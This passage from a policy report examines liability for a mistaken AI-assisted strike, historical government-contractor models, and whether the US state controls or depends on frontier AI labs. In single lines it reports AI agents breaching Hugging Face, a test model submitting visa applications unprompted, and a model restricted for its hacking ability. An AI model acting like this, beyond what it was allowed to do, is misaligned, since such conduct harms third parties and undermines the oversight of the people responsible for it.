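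Iran's government has also submitted evidence about Minab to courts in the United States and four European countries, according to the state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran says lawsuits filed in US, four European countries over US attack* (2026). European courts usually treat another country's military operations as immune from civil suits, so these cases may do more to publicize the evidence than to win compensation.

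### How the government can take on the risk

The government can indemnify a contractor, which means promising to cover its losses. Agencies generally need a statute to make an open-ended promise of this kind, because the Antideficiency Act bars officials from committing money that Congress has not provided. Two laws provide for indemnities, and the SAFETY Act limits liability instead.

| Law | Harm covered | Who pays |
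|---|---|---|
| Public Law 85-804 (1958) | Unusually hazardous or nuclear risks that a defense-related contract defines | The government, for losses that insurance does not cover |
| SAFETY Act (2002) | Acts of terrorism involving an approved anti-terrorism technology | The seller, up to a fixed amount of insurance |
| Price-Anderson Act (1957), power plants | Nuclear accidents | The operator's insurer, then a pool that all large reactor operators fund |
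| Price-Anderson Act, Energy Department contractors | Nuclear accidents | The government, up to a limit |

Public Law 85-804 most closely fits the targeting example. A senior official could approve a clause that defines mistaken target identification by the model as an unusually hazardous risk. The government would then pay judgments against the lab that exceed its insurance, unless the lab's top managers had acted in bad faith. The clause would not make it easier for the nurse to win a judgment.

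The SAFETY Act would not protect a contractor from claims over a mistaken American airstrike, because the strike is not an act of terrorism. The law better suits a system that screens airport baggage for bombs. If the Department of Homeland Security gives such a product its highest level of approval, courts presume that the government contractor defense applies.

Price-Anderson limits companies' liability but also gives victims a source of money. Each large power plant carries about $500 million in insurance, and the industry pool raises the total to roughly $16 billion. After a serious enough accident, companies also give up some of their usual legal defenses, so victims don't have to prove carelessness. The Energy Department's indemnity can extend to its contractors' suppliers, so OpenAI could probably claim protection if its model contributed to a nuclear accident at Los Alamos, but not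 if the model's bad advice caused an ordinary chemical fire.

Apart from that possibility, none of these laws is publicly known to cover an AI lab for harm its model causes. The Intercept's account of the Pentagon contract papers mentions no indemnity, though the redactions could hide one. Labs have had more reason to ask for indemnity since the *Hencely* ruling in April. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reports that the decision has led defense contractors to reconsider their risks and prices.

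### The argument that nobody is liable

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) argued that nobody might answer for killings by fully autonomous weapons. A commander is criminally responsible for a subordinate's crimes only if the commander knew or should have known about them and could have prevented or punished them. A machine cannot form criminal intent, and its commander may not foresee what it will do. Immunity protects the military from most civil suits, and the government contractor defense protects many manufacturers.

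The argument applies less directly when a human approves each target, as Pentagon policy requires. But an honest mistake about a building is usually not a war crime, so the officer who approved the target may face no criminal charge. The officer can blame the software, its maker can blame the lab's model, and the lab can blame the officer for not checking.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described an "accountability vacuum" for the families in Minab. In late June, Trump said he had not read the Pentagon's report and had seen nothing to make him believe the United States carried out the strike.

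Other remedies do not require a victim to sue. The Pentagon can end a contract or stop using a model. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly misstates its model's accuracy to win a contract may owe three times what the government lost. An employee who exposes the fraud can bring the case and keep a share of the money recovered. These remedies give labs a financial reason to be honest, but the money goes to the government and the whistleblower rather than the victim.

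Inspectors general can examine classified records that a plaintiff may never see, but they cannot award damages. Congress can compel testimony, change the law and provide compensation. On July 13, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release its findings on the Minab school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but it had still not published them by late October. When Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, their committee chairs will be able to subpoena the review.

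Lawfare published an argument that the Pentagon, not the use of AI, is responsible for Minab. If that is right, inspectors and lawmakers are well placed to find the failure and correct it. The families would still need someone to compensate them. Congress could create a no-fault fund, an idea Human Rights Watch also considered, which would pay victims without requiring them to prove which system or person made the mistake.

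## Earlier government-contractor models

If Congress wants to divide responsibility more clearly between agencies and AI labs, it can study how the government has hired private firms for dangerous or urgent work before. Trump's Genesis order invoked the Manhattan Project, in which Du Pont and the University of California helped build the atomic bomb. AT&T later ran a nuclear weapons laboratory. NASA hired contractors to reach the Moon, and decades later began buying flights from companies that owned their spacecraft. During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials ordered vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked. Today's AI contracts look more like the newest of these programs than the oldest, in which the government had the most control.

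### The Manhattan Project

In late 1942 the Army asked Du Pont, a chemical company, to build reactors at Hanford, Washington, that would turn uranium into plutonium. By September 1943 scientists had made about four-millionths of a pound of plutonium, and Hanford was supposed to produce about a pound a day. Those figures come from *1943 Memorandum Construction* (1943), the government and Du Pont's joint description of the work. It also records that Du Pont stressed its complete inexperience and accepted the job reluctantly.

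The government owned the Hanford plant and its plutonium, decided how to use them, and paid all of Du Pont's costs. Du Pont took a fee of one dollar on a project of about half a billion dollars, partly because critics had called it a "merchant of death" for selling munitions in the First World War. It also kept the right to leave nine months after the war ended. General Electric took over the plant in 1946. Du Pont later agreed to build a plant for the hydrogen bomb on the same terms, with a one-dollar fee and all patents going to the government, according to Time's *How to Make a Buck*.

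Du Pont recommended the equipment, scientists at the University of Chicago reviewed its choices, and the government accepted them. Officials therefore had a second opinion, but it was not always independent of Du Pont. When Du Pont suggested comparing plutonium with two other routes to a bomb, the government set up a five-member committee that included three people from Du Pont.

According to the memorandum, a few seconds near an unshielded reactor would be fatal, the failure of 15 of a reactor's 1,500 tubes might disable it, and by-products might "poison" the chain reaction. Such poisoning occurred in September 1944, when the first Hanford reactor lost power soon after it started. It reached full power only because Du Pont's engineers had enlarged the physicists' design to hold about 500 more tubes of uranium.

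Du Pont handled daily safety, while the Army's *General Safety Program* provided for government inspections. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, recalled in his memoir that the United States accepted all responsibility for the unusual hazards and that President Franklin Roosevelt initialed his approval. Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example of the luminous watch-dial* reproduces the passage.

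The University of California had much less influence at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb. Groves had chosen the site and the director, Robert Oppenheimer, before he and the university negotiated a contract in February 1943. According to *The University of California and the Mobilization of Science for National Defense* (Seidel, 1992), neither the Regents, who governed the university, nor its negotiator, Robert Underhill, learned what the laboratory was for. Officials told Underhill that it would never have more than 250 people. The university handled purchasing and business management, but had nobody at the site with authority comparable to Oppenheimer's or the military commander's.

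The scientists had more bargaining power than the university because they could choose other war work. Groves brought in a university partly because some of them refused to join a military laboratory. He still planned to commission the staff as officers later. The physicist Robert Bacher submitted a resignation that would take effect if the military took over, but it never did.

After the war, the University of California Regents tried to end their role at Los Alamos. They stayed partly because Ernest Lawrence, a Berkeley physicist, wanted a new particle accelerator from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that had taken over the nuclear program. The AEC took responsibility for Los Alamos in all but name, and Lawrence got his accelerator. Seidel concludes that the university did not direct the laboratory's work in any meaningful way.

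The AEC planned its national laboratories around a similar division. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield* describes a plan in which the government would own the buildings and equipment, and universities would supply the scientists and leadership. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory still has this arrangement. Under *Contract No. DE-AC02-05CH11231*, the Department of Energy provides the land, buildings and equipment, which it owns or leases, and the University of California runs the laboratory.

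### AT&T at Sandia

The university also wanted to give up Sandia, a branch of Los Alamos in Albuquerque that assembled bombs and made parts for them. The AEC wanted an industrial company to run it. In May 1949 President Harry Truman (1949) wrote to AT&T's president, Leroy Wilson, that the company had an opportunity to render "an exceptional service in the national interest".

Four months earlier, the Justice Department had filed an antitrust suit to separate AT&T from its manufacturing arm, Western Electric. *Contracting in the National Interest* (Furman, 1988) reports that Wilson pointed out the suit would break up the combination that made AT&T suitable for Sandia. He wanted the record to show that the government had approached AT&T, not the reverse. The suit went ahead, but AT&T kept Western Electric in a 1956 settlement. The government was similarly divided over Anthropic in 2026.

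AT&T insisted on working without profit or fee. General James McCormack of the AEC wanted to pay a fee so that the agency could criticize the operation and "make AT&T pay for blunders". A customer can withhold a fee after poor work, but it has less leverage over a company that charges none. AT&T won, and it asked for more freedom in return for giving up the fee. The contract required AT&T to follow "good industrial practice" rather than a detailed list of allowed costs.

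The government owned almost everything else, including the buildings and furnishings. It could demand any record and decided whether to patent an employee's invention. Sandia Corporation, the subsidiary that ran the laboratory, had $1,000 in capital, which it put into savings bonds. When a US marshal came on legal business in 1979, staff showed him a box containing the corporation's entire assets, in the form of a bond.

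The AEC was responsible for security rules, and Sandia's managers carried them out. The government reimbursed all costs unless senior officers acted in bad faith or with willful misconduct. It also agreed to pay for injuries to outsiders, even if the contractor had been negligent. AT&T risked its reputation, but the public would bear nearly all the financial cost of a mistake.

This arrangement made it easy to change operators. About 1,700 university employees moved to Sandia Corporation's payroll in November 1949, and only 14 people came from AT&T's companies. Martin Marietta replaced AT&T in 1993. The current operator receives a fixed fee on top of its costs, according to HigherGov's *DENA0003525*.

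### The Apollo contractors

NASA spent roughly 90% of its Apollo budget on contractors. North American Aviation built the command module, which carried astronauts to lunar orbit and back, and Grumman built the lander. NASA set the main requirements, paid the companies' costs plus a fee, owned the spacecraft and decided when to launch. It also owned some of the factories, including the one in New Orleans where Boeing built the first stage of the Saturn V Moon rocket.

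NASA's engineers could judge this work because some had done it themselves. Staff at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama had built most of the first stages for an earlier rocket, the Saturn I, before industry took over.

Three astronauts died in January 1967 when fire broke out in an Apollo command module during a ground test. NASA had approved a design with a pure-oxygen atmosphere, flammable materials and a hatch that the crew couldn't open quickly. More than a year earlier, a NASA review had criticized the management of North American, the contractor that built the module. NASA had the power to stop the program before the fire but used it only afterward, when it kept astronauts on the ground for about 21 months while the company redesigned the module.

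### The Challenger launch decision

The space shuttle had a similar division of work. Morton Thiokol made the shuttle's solid-fuel boosters, which relied on rubber O-rings to seal the joints between segments. From 1982, NASA listed the O-rings as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the vehicle. After O-ring damage on a 1985 flight, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, waived it for six flights in a row, according to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*.

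On January 27, 1986, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26 degrees Fahrenheit for Challenger's launch the next morning. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight were at 53 degrees, and they let soot past the first seal. Thiokol's engineers told NASA in a teleconference that it should not launch below 53 degrees. The company's executives agreed at first, according to The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger*.

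George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said the recommendation "appalled" him but added that he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy disputed the engineers' reasoning. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about 30. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept objecting. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision, and the company sent NASA a signed recommendation to launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.

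Either organization could have stopped the launch, but each deferred to the other. Hardy relied on Thiokol to say no, and Thiokol's managers changed their answer after he and Mulloy objected. The commission concluded that they did so "to accommodate a major customer". Lund testified that Thiokol usually had to prove its boosters were ready to fly, but that night he thought he had to prove they would fail, and he couldn't.

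The warning also never reached the NASA officials in charge of the shuttle program and the launch. Gene Thomas, the launch director, testified that he would not have launched if he had known. The formal paperwork did not alert them either, because Thiokol had certified the boosters on January 9 without mentioning the O-ring problem.

The Rogers Commission mainly blamed poor communication and management at Marshall. *Power to Explore*, a history of the center, notes that this interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident. But the commission also said that both organizations had earlier failed to recognize the faulty joint as a problem, then failed to fix it, and finally accepted it as a flight risk. Better communication that night would probably have delayed the launch, but it would not have fixed the joint.

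Weak government control does not explain the accident, because NASA owned the shuttle, paid for it, set its requirements and could ground it. A similar failure could occur if a lab's engineers doubted a model that the Pentagon wanted within 30 days of release. They might have a few worrying test results but no proof that the model would fail in combat, and their managers might not want to disappoint a customer. A contract could reduce this risk by requiring that the engineers' objections go directly to the official who approves the model's use.

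### Commercial cargo and crew

In 2006 NASA began helping companies develop spacecraft to carry cargo to the International Space Station. It used Space Act agreements, its version of the other transaction agreements that the Pentagon later signed with AI labs. NASA paid a fixed sum each time a company reached a milestone, and the company covered the remaining costs and owned the result. When Rocketplane Kistler failed to raise enough private money, NASA ended its agreement and chose another company. SpaceX's Dragon reached the station in 2012.

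NASA could not make companies meet its safety requirements under a Space Act agreement, so it used ordinary procurement contracts for the final stage of developing capsules to carry astronauts. In 2014 it awarded contracts worth up to $4.2 billion to Boeing and $2.6 billion to SpaceX. The companies own their capsules and can sell flights to other customers, but NASA must certify a capsule before it flies regular NASA crew missions.

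Because the price was fixed, Boeing had to cover its own cost overruns, and it lost more than $2 billion on its Starliner capsule. In 2024 several thrusters failed on Starliner's first flight with astronauts. Boeing argued that the capsule could bring the two crew members home safely. NASA disagreed, returned it empty and later brought the astronauts back in a SpaceX capsule. Unlike in 1986, the agency was more cautious than its contractor. It could act on that caution because it had its own engineers to study the data, the final say over its astronauts, and a second supplier.

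### Operation Warp Speed

In May 2020 the Trump administration launched Operation Warp Speed to accelerate the development and production of COVID-19 vaccines. It backed several companies at once because some vaccines would probably fail. Moderna worked with government scientists and received up to $955 million for development. Pfizer paid for its own share of development. In July 2020 Pfizer signed a $1.95 billion agreement to supply 100 million doses, which the government would pay for only after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized the vaccine and Pfizer delivered it.

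The companies kept the rights to their vaccines and mostly used private factories. The government owned the doses it bought and decided how to distribute them. Because it did not hold the vaccine rights, it could not simply hand production to another company if Pfizer withdrew.

The FDA, not the officials who bought the vaccines, decided whether they were safe enough to use, under laws that applied to every company with or without a government contract. The FDA wanted a vaccine to be at least 50% effective and asked for a median of two months of follow-up after the final dose. It also kept AstraZeneca's US trial on hold for several weeks after a participant fell ill. AstraZeneca had a government agreement worth up to $1.2 billion, but its vaccine never received US authorization.

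Vaccine makers faced strict testing, but Congress had already limited their liability. Under a 2005 law, people injured by a pandemic vaccine generally cannot sue its maker except for willful misconduct, and must instead apply to a federal compensation program.

### The programs compared

The table applies the five parts of control to each program, with safety responsibility in the last column.

| Program | Owner of plant and product | Who set specifications | Who paid | Who decided on uses | Who could stop work | Who was responsible for safety |
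|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du Pont at Hanford | Government | Du Pont proposed, government accepted | Government | Government | Government, or Du Pont after the war | Du Pont day to day, with Army inspections and government liability |
| University of California at Los Alamos | Government | Army and the laboratory's scientists | Government | Government | Government, or the university after the war | Army and the laboratory's director |
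| AT&T at Sandia | Government | AEC and the military, with design by Sandia | Government | Government | AEC, or AT&T by giving up the contract | Sandia's managers under AEC rules, with government liability |
| Apollo | NASA owned the spacecraft and some plants | NASA | NASA | NASA | NASA | Contractors tested, NASA approved launches |
| Commercial cargo and crew | Companies | NASA set requirements, companies designed | NASA and companies | NASA for its missions, companies for others | NASA for its missions, or companies by withdrawing | Companies, with NASA certification for crews |
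| Operation Warp Speed | Companies, except doses sold to the government | Companies, to FDA standards | Government and companies | Government for its doses, within FDA limits | FDA, or companies by withdrawing | Companies tested, FDA authorized |
| AI labs in 2026 | Labs own models, labs or other companies own chips | Labs | Mostly investors and private customers | Labs and customers, under contracts and law | Labs, or agencies for their own use | Labs test before release, agencies approve their own uses |

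### The argument from precedent

Supporters of a lab-led model can use this history to argue that private ownership of frontier AI need not weaken public control:

1. Private firms have carried out some of the government's most important and dangerous technical work.
2. The government kept control of that work.
3. It can control AI labs by similar means.
4. Therefore, AI labs can serve the state under public control.

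Private firms and universities did the work, while the government mostly kept control. It owned the bombs, laboratories and Moon rockets and decided how to use them. But it often left technical decisions to its contractors, and Hanford benefited from that freedom. Even when the government controlled a project, it could still make fatal decisions, as it did with Apollo and Challenger.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that similar means would work on AI labs. In the earlier programs, the government was usually the only buyer. Nobody else could lawfully buy an American atomic bomb, and there was no other demand for Moon rockets. Du Pont and AT&T had large private businesses, so the government could not easily threaten their survival, but neither could have sold plutonium or bombs to someone else if it had rejected the government's terms. An AI lab can sell the same model to millions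 of other customers. Anthropic lost its Pentagon work in 2026 and still went public that November, valued at about $1.75 trillion.

The government owned Sandia's facilities, and when AT&T took over running the lab, the buildings, records and most of the staff stayed in place. By contrast, the Pentagon could not keep Claude when it replaced Anthropic, and had to move its work to other companies' models. An AI lab would be easier to replace if the government owned a copy of the model's weights and had the right to retrain the model. The government would still need people who could improve the model, and most of them work for the labs.

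The government also employed or hired people who could check its contractors' work. The Army had the University of Chicago's physicists, and NASA had engineers who had built rockets. The national laboratories have comparable knowledge of nuclear weapons, but much less experience training frontier models. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, is small. A bigger budget might not be enough, since officials would have to compete with the AI labs for the same experts.

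A defender of the argument can reply that commercial space and vaccines had already departed from the older pattern. SpaceX owned its capsule and sold flights to private customers, and Pfizer owned its vaccine and had buyers around the world. The government still got useful products and could refuse unsafe ones, so public control over safety does not require government ownership or a single buyer.

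That reply is right about ownership, but the government kept other powers in both programs. NASA could refuse to put its astronauts on a capsule, and it had enough engineers to make that judgment. The Pentagon can also refuse to use a model, but that protects only its own operations. The FDA could keep a vaccine off the American market, whereas a frontier model needs no federal approval before its release. Vaccine makers also generally need the FDA's approval before a major manufacturing change, while FedRAMP lets a company add a new model to an approved service and notify agencies afterward.

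The Pentagon could copy part of the vaccine arrangement without a new law by paying for each version of an AI model only after independent testers had passed it. Pfizer accepted a similar condition for an order worth almost $2 billion, but it already needed FDA authorization to sell its vaccine to anyone in the United States. An AI lab needs no such authorization, so it could turn down the Pentagon's condition and still release the same model to the public.

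## Soft nationalization or state dependence

An AI lab can refuse the Pentagon's conditions and still sell its models to everyone else, but in June 2026 a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for 18 days. Some writers see such orders as steps in a slow government takeover of the labs, while others think the government needs the labs too much to direct them.

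### What the two terms mean

Soft nationalization is the gradual growth of state control over private labs without the state taking shares or legal title. It differs from regulation, which sets the same rules for every company of a given type and leaves each free to make its other decisions. It also differs from ordinary procurement, where the buyer's terms cover only what it buys, so a lab can supply one version of a model to the Pentagon and another to everyone else.

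Under soft nationalization, officials have enough influence over a lab, which may come through rules and contracts, to change what it trains or releases for all its customers. One contract or reporting rule is not enough, because by that standard banks, airlines and companies that make army boots would also count as softly nationalized.

State dependence is the opposite condition, in which the government cannot do without suppliers whose decisions it cannot direct. The Pentagon has no say over how an office-furniture company designs its chairs, but it doesn't depend on that company because it can buy chairs elsewhere. A government can also stop depending on one lab while still depending on labs in general, as the Pentagon did when it replaced Claude with other companies' models.

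Both conditions can hold at once. Officials might control how soldiers use today's model and have no influence over the next one.

### The forecast of a government project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have a government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, he argued that AI much smarter than humans would decide wars, so officials would not leave it under a chief executive's command. He also argued that labs could not keep their models from Chinese spies without help from intelligence agencies. In his view, competition would tempt labs to rush past safety problems, and ordinary regulation would be too slow to stop them. Aschenbrenner doubted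 that the government would be competent, but thought that leaving AGI to private labs would be worse.

Aschenbrenner's chapter left open what the labs' legal relationship to the government would be. He thought they might "voluntarily" agree to merge into a joint venture, then work with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. But *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blogger's review of his predictions, describes the chapter as a call for the largest peacetime industrial nationalization in American history.

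*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study that drew on interviews with more than 100 specialists, notes that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists three ways to create a national project: nationalize the developers, build a separate state project, or partner with companies.

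*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains how a partnership led by the United States and its allies could absorb the labs without banning private training. Chipmakers would give the partnership priority in buying their most advanced chips, and perhaps eventually sell them only to it. A lab that wanted to train a frontier model would then have to join. The number of frontier projects might fall from about four to one.

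| Aschenbrenner's forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI gives a frightening demonstration, such as hacking critical systems by itself | OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in May, and Anthropic restricted Mythos because of its hacking ability |
| Washington becomes alarmed around 2026 or 2027 | Trump issued two directives on AI security in June, then created a task force in October |
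| The leading labs "voluntarily" merge | The labs still compete, though six companies' leaders signed a voluntary safety accord |
| Congress provides trillions of dollars for chips and power | Private investors and companies pay for most of both |
| A few hundred core researchers move to a secure site | No such move is publicly known |

Aschenbrenner was largely right that the government would become alarmed about AI. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes the June directives as a turn toward a "more cautious, custodial stance" after the administration had placed relatively few restrictions on companies. The merger and public money he predicted have not followed, but his deadline has not passed. He also expected the government to act as it did in the COVID-19 pandemic, when officials ignored the danger for weeks and then shut down the country, so slow change through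 2026 does little to refute him.

### The argument that small levers add up

*Soft Nationalization*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, offers a more gradual forecast in reply to Aschenbrenner. It lists 13 groups of policy levers, ranging from contracts and incident reports to government seats on a lab's board. Officials would pull them one after another as their security worries grew, and would take full ownership only as a last resort. The argument has four steps:

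1. Officials have several powers over AI labs, or can get them without new laws.
2. Every lab needs something that officials can withhold.
3. Concessions accumulate, because a lab that resists one official risks trouble with others.
4. Officials can therefore change a lab's most important decisions without owning it.

The first step is well supported. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, identifies promising powers in the Defense Production Act, export rules, emergency economic law and conditions on federal funding. The government can use these powers without owning the labs. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) compares AI with nuclear technology and space launch, where the government sought control over strategic uses while private companies took part under license.

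The Commerce Department's June order is the clearest evidence for the second step, because Anthropic needed permission to serve foreign users and lost it overnight. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) treats frontier AI as a national asset that a government can withdraw from other countries through export controls. Countries without labs of their own depend on both an American company and the American officials who can cut off its exports.

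Step three is doubtful because officials can give up control as well as gain it. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes the United States as already on the soft-nationalization path, and cites President Biden's 2023 order requiring developers of powerful models to share safety-test results with the government. Trump revoked that order.

Different officials also use their powers over the labs in conflicting ways, and without coordination, those small powers don't add up to control. While the Pentagon was excluding Anthropic, civilian agencies were making new deals with it. A lab that has trouble with one agency may find support in another.

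A reader of the LessWrong essay raised a different objection, that a sufficiently frightened government would find a way around the legal and economic obstacles, and the result would be full nationalization or something indistinguishable from it. On that view, soft nationalization describes only the years before a crisis.

### What the Super Intelligence Force may do

On October 4, 2026, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, which might do the coordinating. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management; and Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's risk memo on Anthropic. They coordinate federal work on AI and report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director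 Jay Clayton* (2026).

The Force adopted its charter at a meeting on October 15. It has 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that the Force would commission a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account relayed by Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

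Michael is responsible for a reporting system meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the September safety accord. The Force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. That week the Force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

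No public account of the charter mentions a power to fine a lab, order a test or block a release. But the Force's leaders have powers in their own agencies. The FTC can investigate a company for deceiving consumers, and the Pentagon can exclude a supplier. A lab therefore has good reason to heed a joint warning from Ferguson and Michael, even if the Force itself cannot enforce it.

The Justice Department launched a separate Super Intelligence Task Force in November. Its task is to keep the technology from manipulation by "bad actors at home or abroad", according to *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (Bonk, 2026). That suggests it will focus on people who attack or misuse AI rather than on the labs' own decisions.

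### Federal shares in AI labs

The administration has also considered owning part of the labs. It already holds shares in other technology companies, including a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel that it acquired in 2025 without taking a board seat.

On June 5, 2026, Trump said the government might take direct stakes in AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund". Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further, while Anthropic was not involved. The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty* describes talks about buying shares before the labs went public and an emerging coalition of left- and right-wing politicians.

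In July the Financial Times reported that Sam Altman was floating a 5% government stake in each leading AI company (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). *OpenAI's 5% stake pitch pulls AI deeper into Washington* (Wang, 2026) describes the idea as a way for OpenAI to ease political pressure over the risks of its models and over who shares the profits. These were only proposals and talks, and no completed federal stake in an AI lab is publicly known.

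A 5% stake could be very valuable but give the government little control. At Anthropic's valuation of about $1.75 trillion when it went public, 5% would be worth nearly $90 billion, more than 100 times the combined ceilings of the four Pentagon awards. With ordinary shares, the government would have about 5% of the votes, too few to replace a lab's managers or delay a model's release.

A single "golden share", which lets its holder veto certain decisions, would give officials far more control than ordinary shares. The government obtained one in U.S. Steel in 2025. Ordinary shares might even weaken oversight, because delaying a model to make it safer could lower the value of the public's investment.

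### The argument that the state follows the labs

Officials and critics with quite different aims have supplied the parts of the dependence argument. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. The government needs frontier models for important work.
2. It lacks the experts to build comparable models or to judge the ones it buys.
3. The labs get most of their money elsewhere, so they can refuse its terms.
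4. They have enough political influence to prevent laws that would impose those terms.
5. The government therefore has to take whatever models the labs choose to build.

President Trump has accepted part of the first step. In his June memorandum on national security AI, he blamed earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors", according to the White House. He told agencies to adopt models from several companies and allowed them to develop their own where commercial products did not meet their needs. He also asked for a plan for secure government computing facilities and an AI test range, if Congress funds them.

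The memorandum's waivers are stronger evidence that some suppliers are hard to replace, because an agency may cite "operational imperatives" to keep a company that has repeatedly defied the policy.

To build expertise, the memorandum orders special hiring and pay, and a reserve of AI specialists from outside government. The Office of Personnel Management also runs the US Tech Force, which aims to hire 1,000 technical fellows a year to speed up agencies' use of AI. *US Tech Force*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, says the program could bring major benefits but is likely to face steep challenges. Even if the program succeeds, fellows who can install a chatbot at an agency may not be able to train a frontier model or find a hidden flaw in one.

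The labs depend little on the Pentagon, which provides only a small part of their revenue. They depend more on the government as a whole, because even a lab that can do without federal contracts may need an export license or a data center permit.

Political influence is harder to demonstrate. At the launch of the September accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The labs may have persuaded the administration to take that position, or it may have wanted fast AI development for its own reasons. The labs have also lost some fights. California passed a safety law for the largest developers, and voters approved dozens of local limits on AI infrastructure.

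Even if the first four steps hold, competition weakens the conclusion. When Anthropic refused "any lawful use", the Pentagon found other labs that accepted it. Officials can play companies off against each other over contract terms, prices and safeguards. They have much less influence over choices that all the labs make the same way, such as how quickly to train more capable models.

### Proposals for Congress or a public body

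Some writers think neither officials nor executives are accountable enough to be left in charge. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that frontier AI has no single center of control, and that an agreement among the labs would not bind them. One of its proposals is a register of decisions for every program that deploys frontier systems. Officials could classify a record's contents but not its existence, so a congressional committee would at least know which records to demand.

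*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts the legal power to decide whether new models can be trained and whether a system can receive wider permissions. Technical staff as well as leaders could call an emergency pause, and developers would have to show that a model was safe before moving to the next stage. The plan assumes a single central project, which does not exist, but Congress could give a similar board authority over private labs.

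Others favor public ownership. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, rests on the claim that market incentives drew both labs away from their promises to serve humanity. Investors have not rejected Anthropic, whose shares rose on their first day of trading, so the essay's condition for nationalizing it has not yet been met.

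*The National Security Case for Public AI*, a Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator paper, argues for public AI partly because a government with its own developers could judge private products better. In his notes on the paper, Glenn Lockwood called that reasoning nonsensical because experts at leading labs earn far more than taxpayers would consider affordable. A congressional board would also struggle to afford these experts, though it would need fewer to review a model than a public lab would need to build one.

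Congress has the best claim to set the terms, because voters can remove its members and its laws bind both agencies and labs. The Institute for Law & AI's memorandum concludes that a robust system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation. But lawmakers have been slow to limit even military AI. Even with Democrats in control of Congress, a bill will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house.

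### Observations that would tell the theories apart

A lab changing its training plans under state pressure would be strong evidence of soft nationalization, but no clear case is public. The Commerce Department's June order, which briefly changed what Anthropic could offer, concerned who could use the models, not how the company trained them. Anthropic and OpenAI might have kept the details of their encryption findings secret without any pressure. To tell whether pressure changed a decision, an outsider would need to know what the lab had planned before officials contacted it.

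A government does not depend on a supplier it can replace without loss. The Pentagon replaced Claude in most of its classified work but has not published a comparison of the results. The National Security Agency's reported use of Mythos suggests that some officials saw no equal substitute. To show that it does not depend on the labs as a group, an agency would have to do the same work with a model it could run and improve without them.

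Labs' refusals of government requests are mixed evidence of state control. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic for keeping two usage limits, but it signed agreements with OpenAI, which says it rejected a clause on refusals, and with Google, which had withdrawn from a drone competition. Anthropic, by contrast, publicly rejected a term that Hegseth wanted in every AI contract. Officials may tolerate small refusals from a useful supplier but punish a supplier that challenges their authority. Anthropic lost business because of the exclusion but kept its limits.
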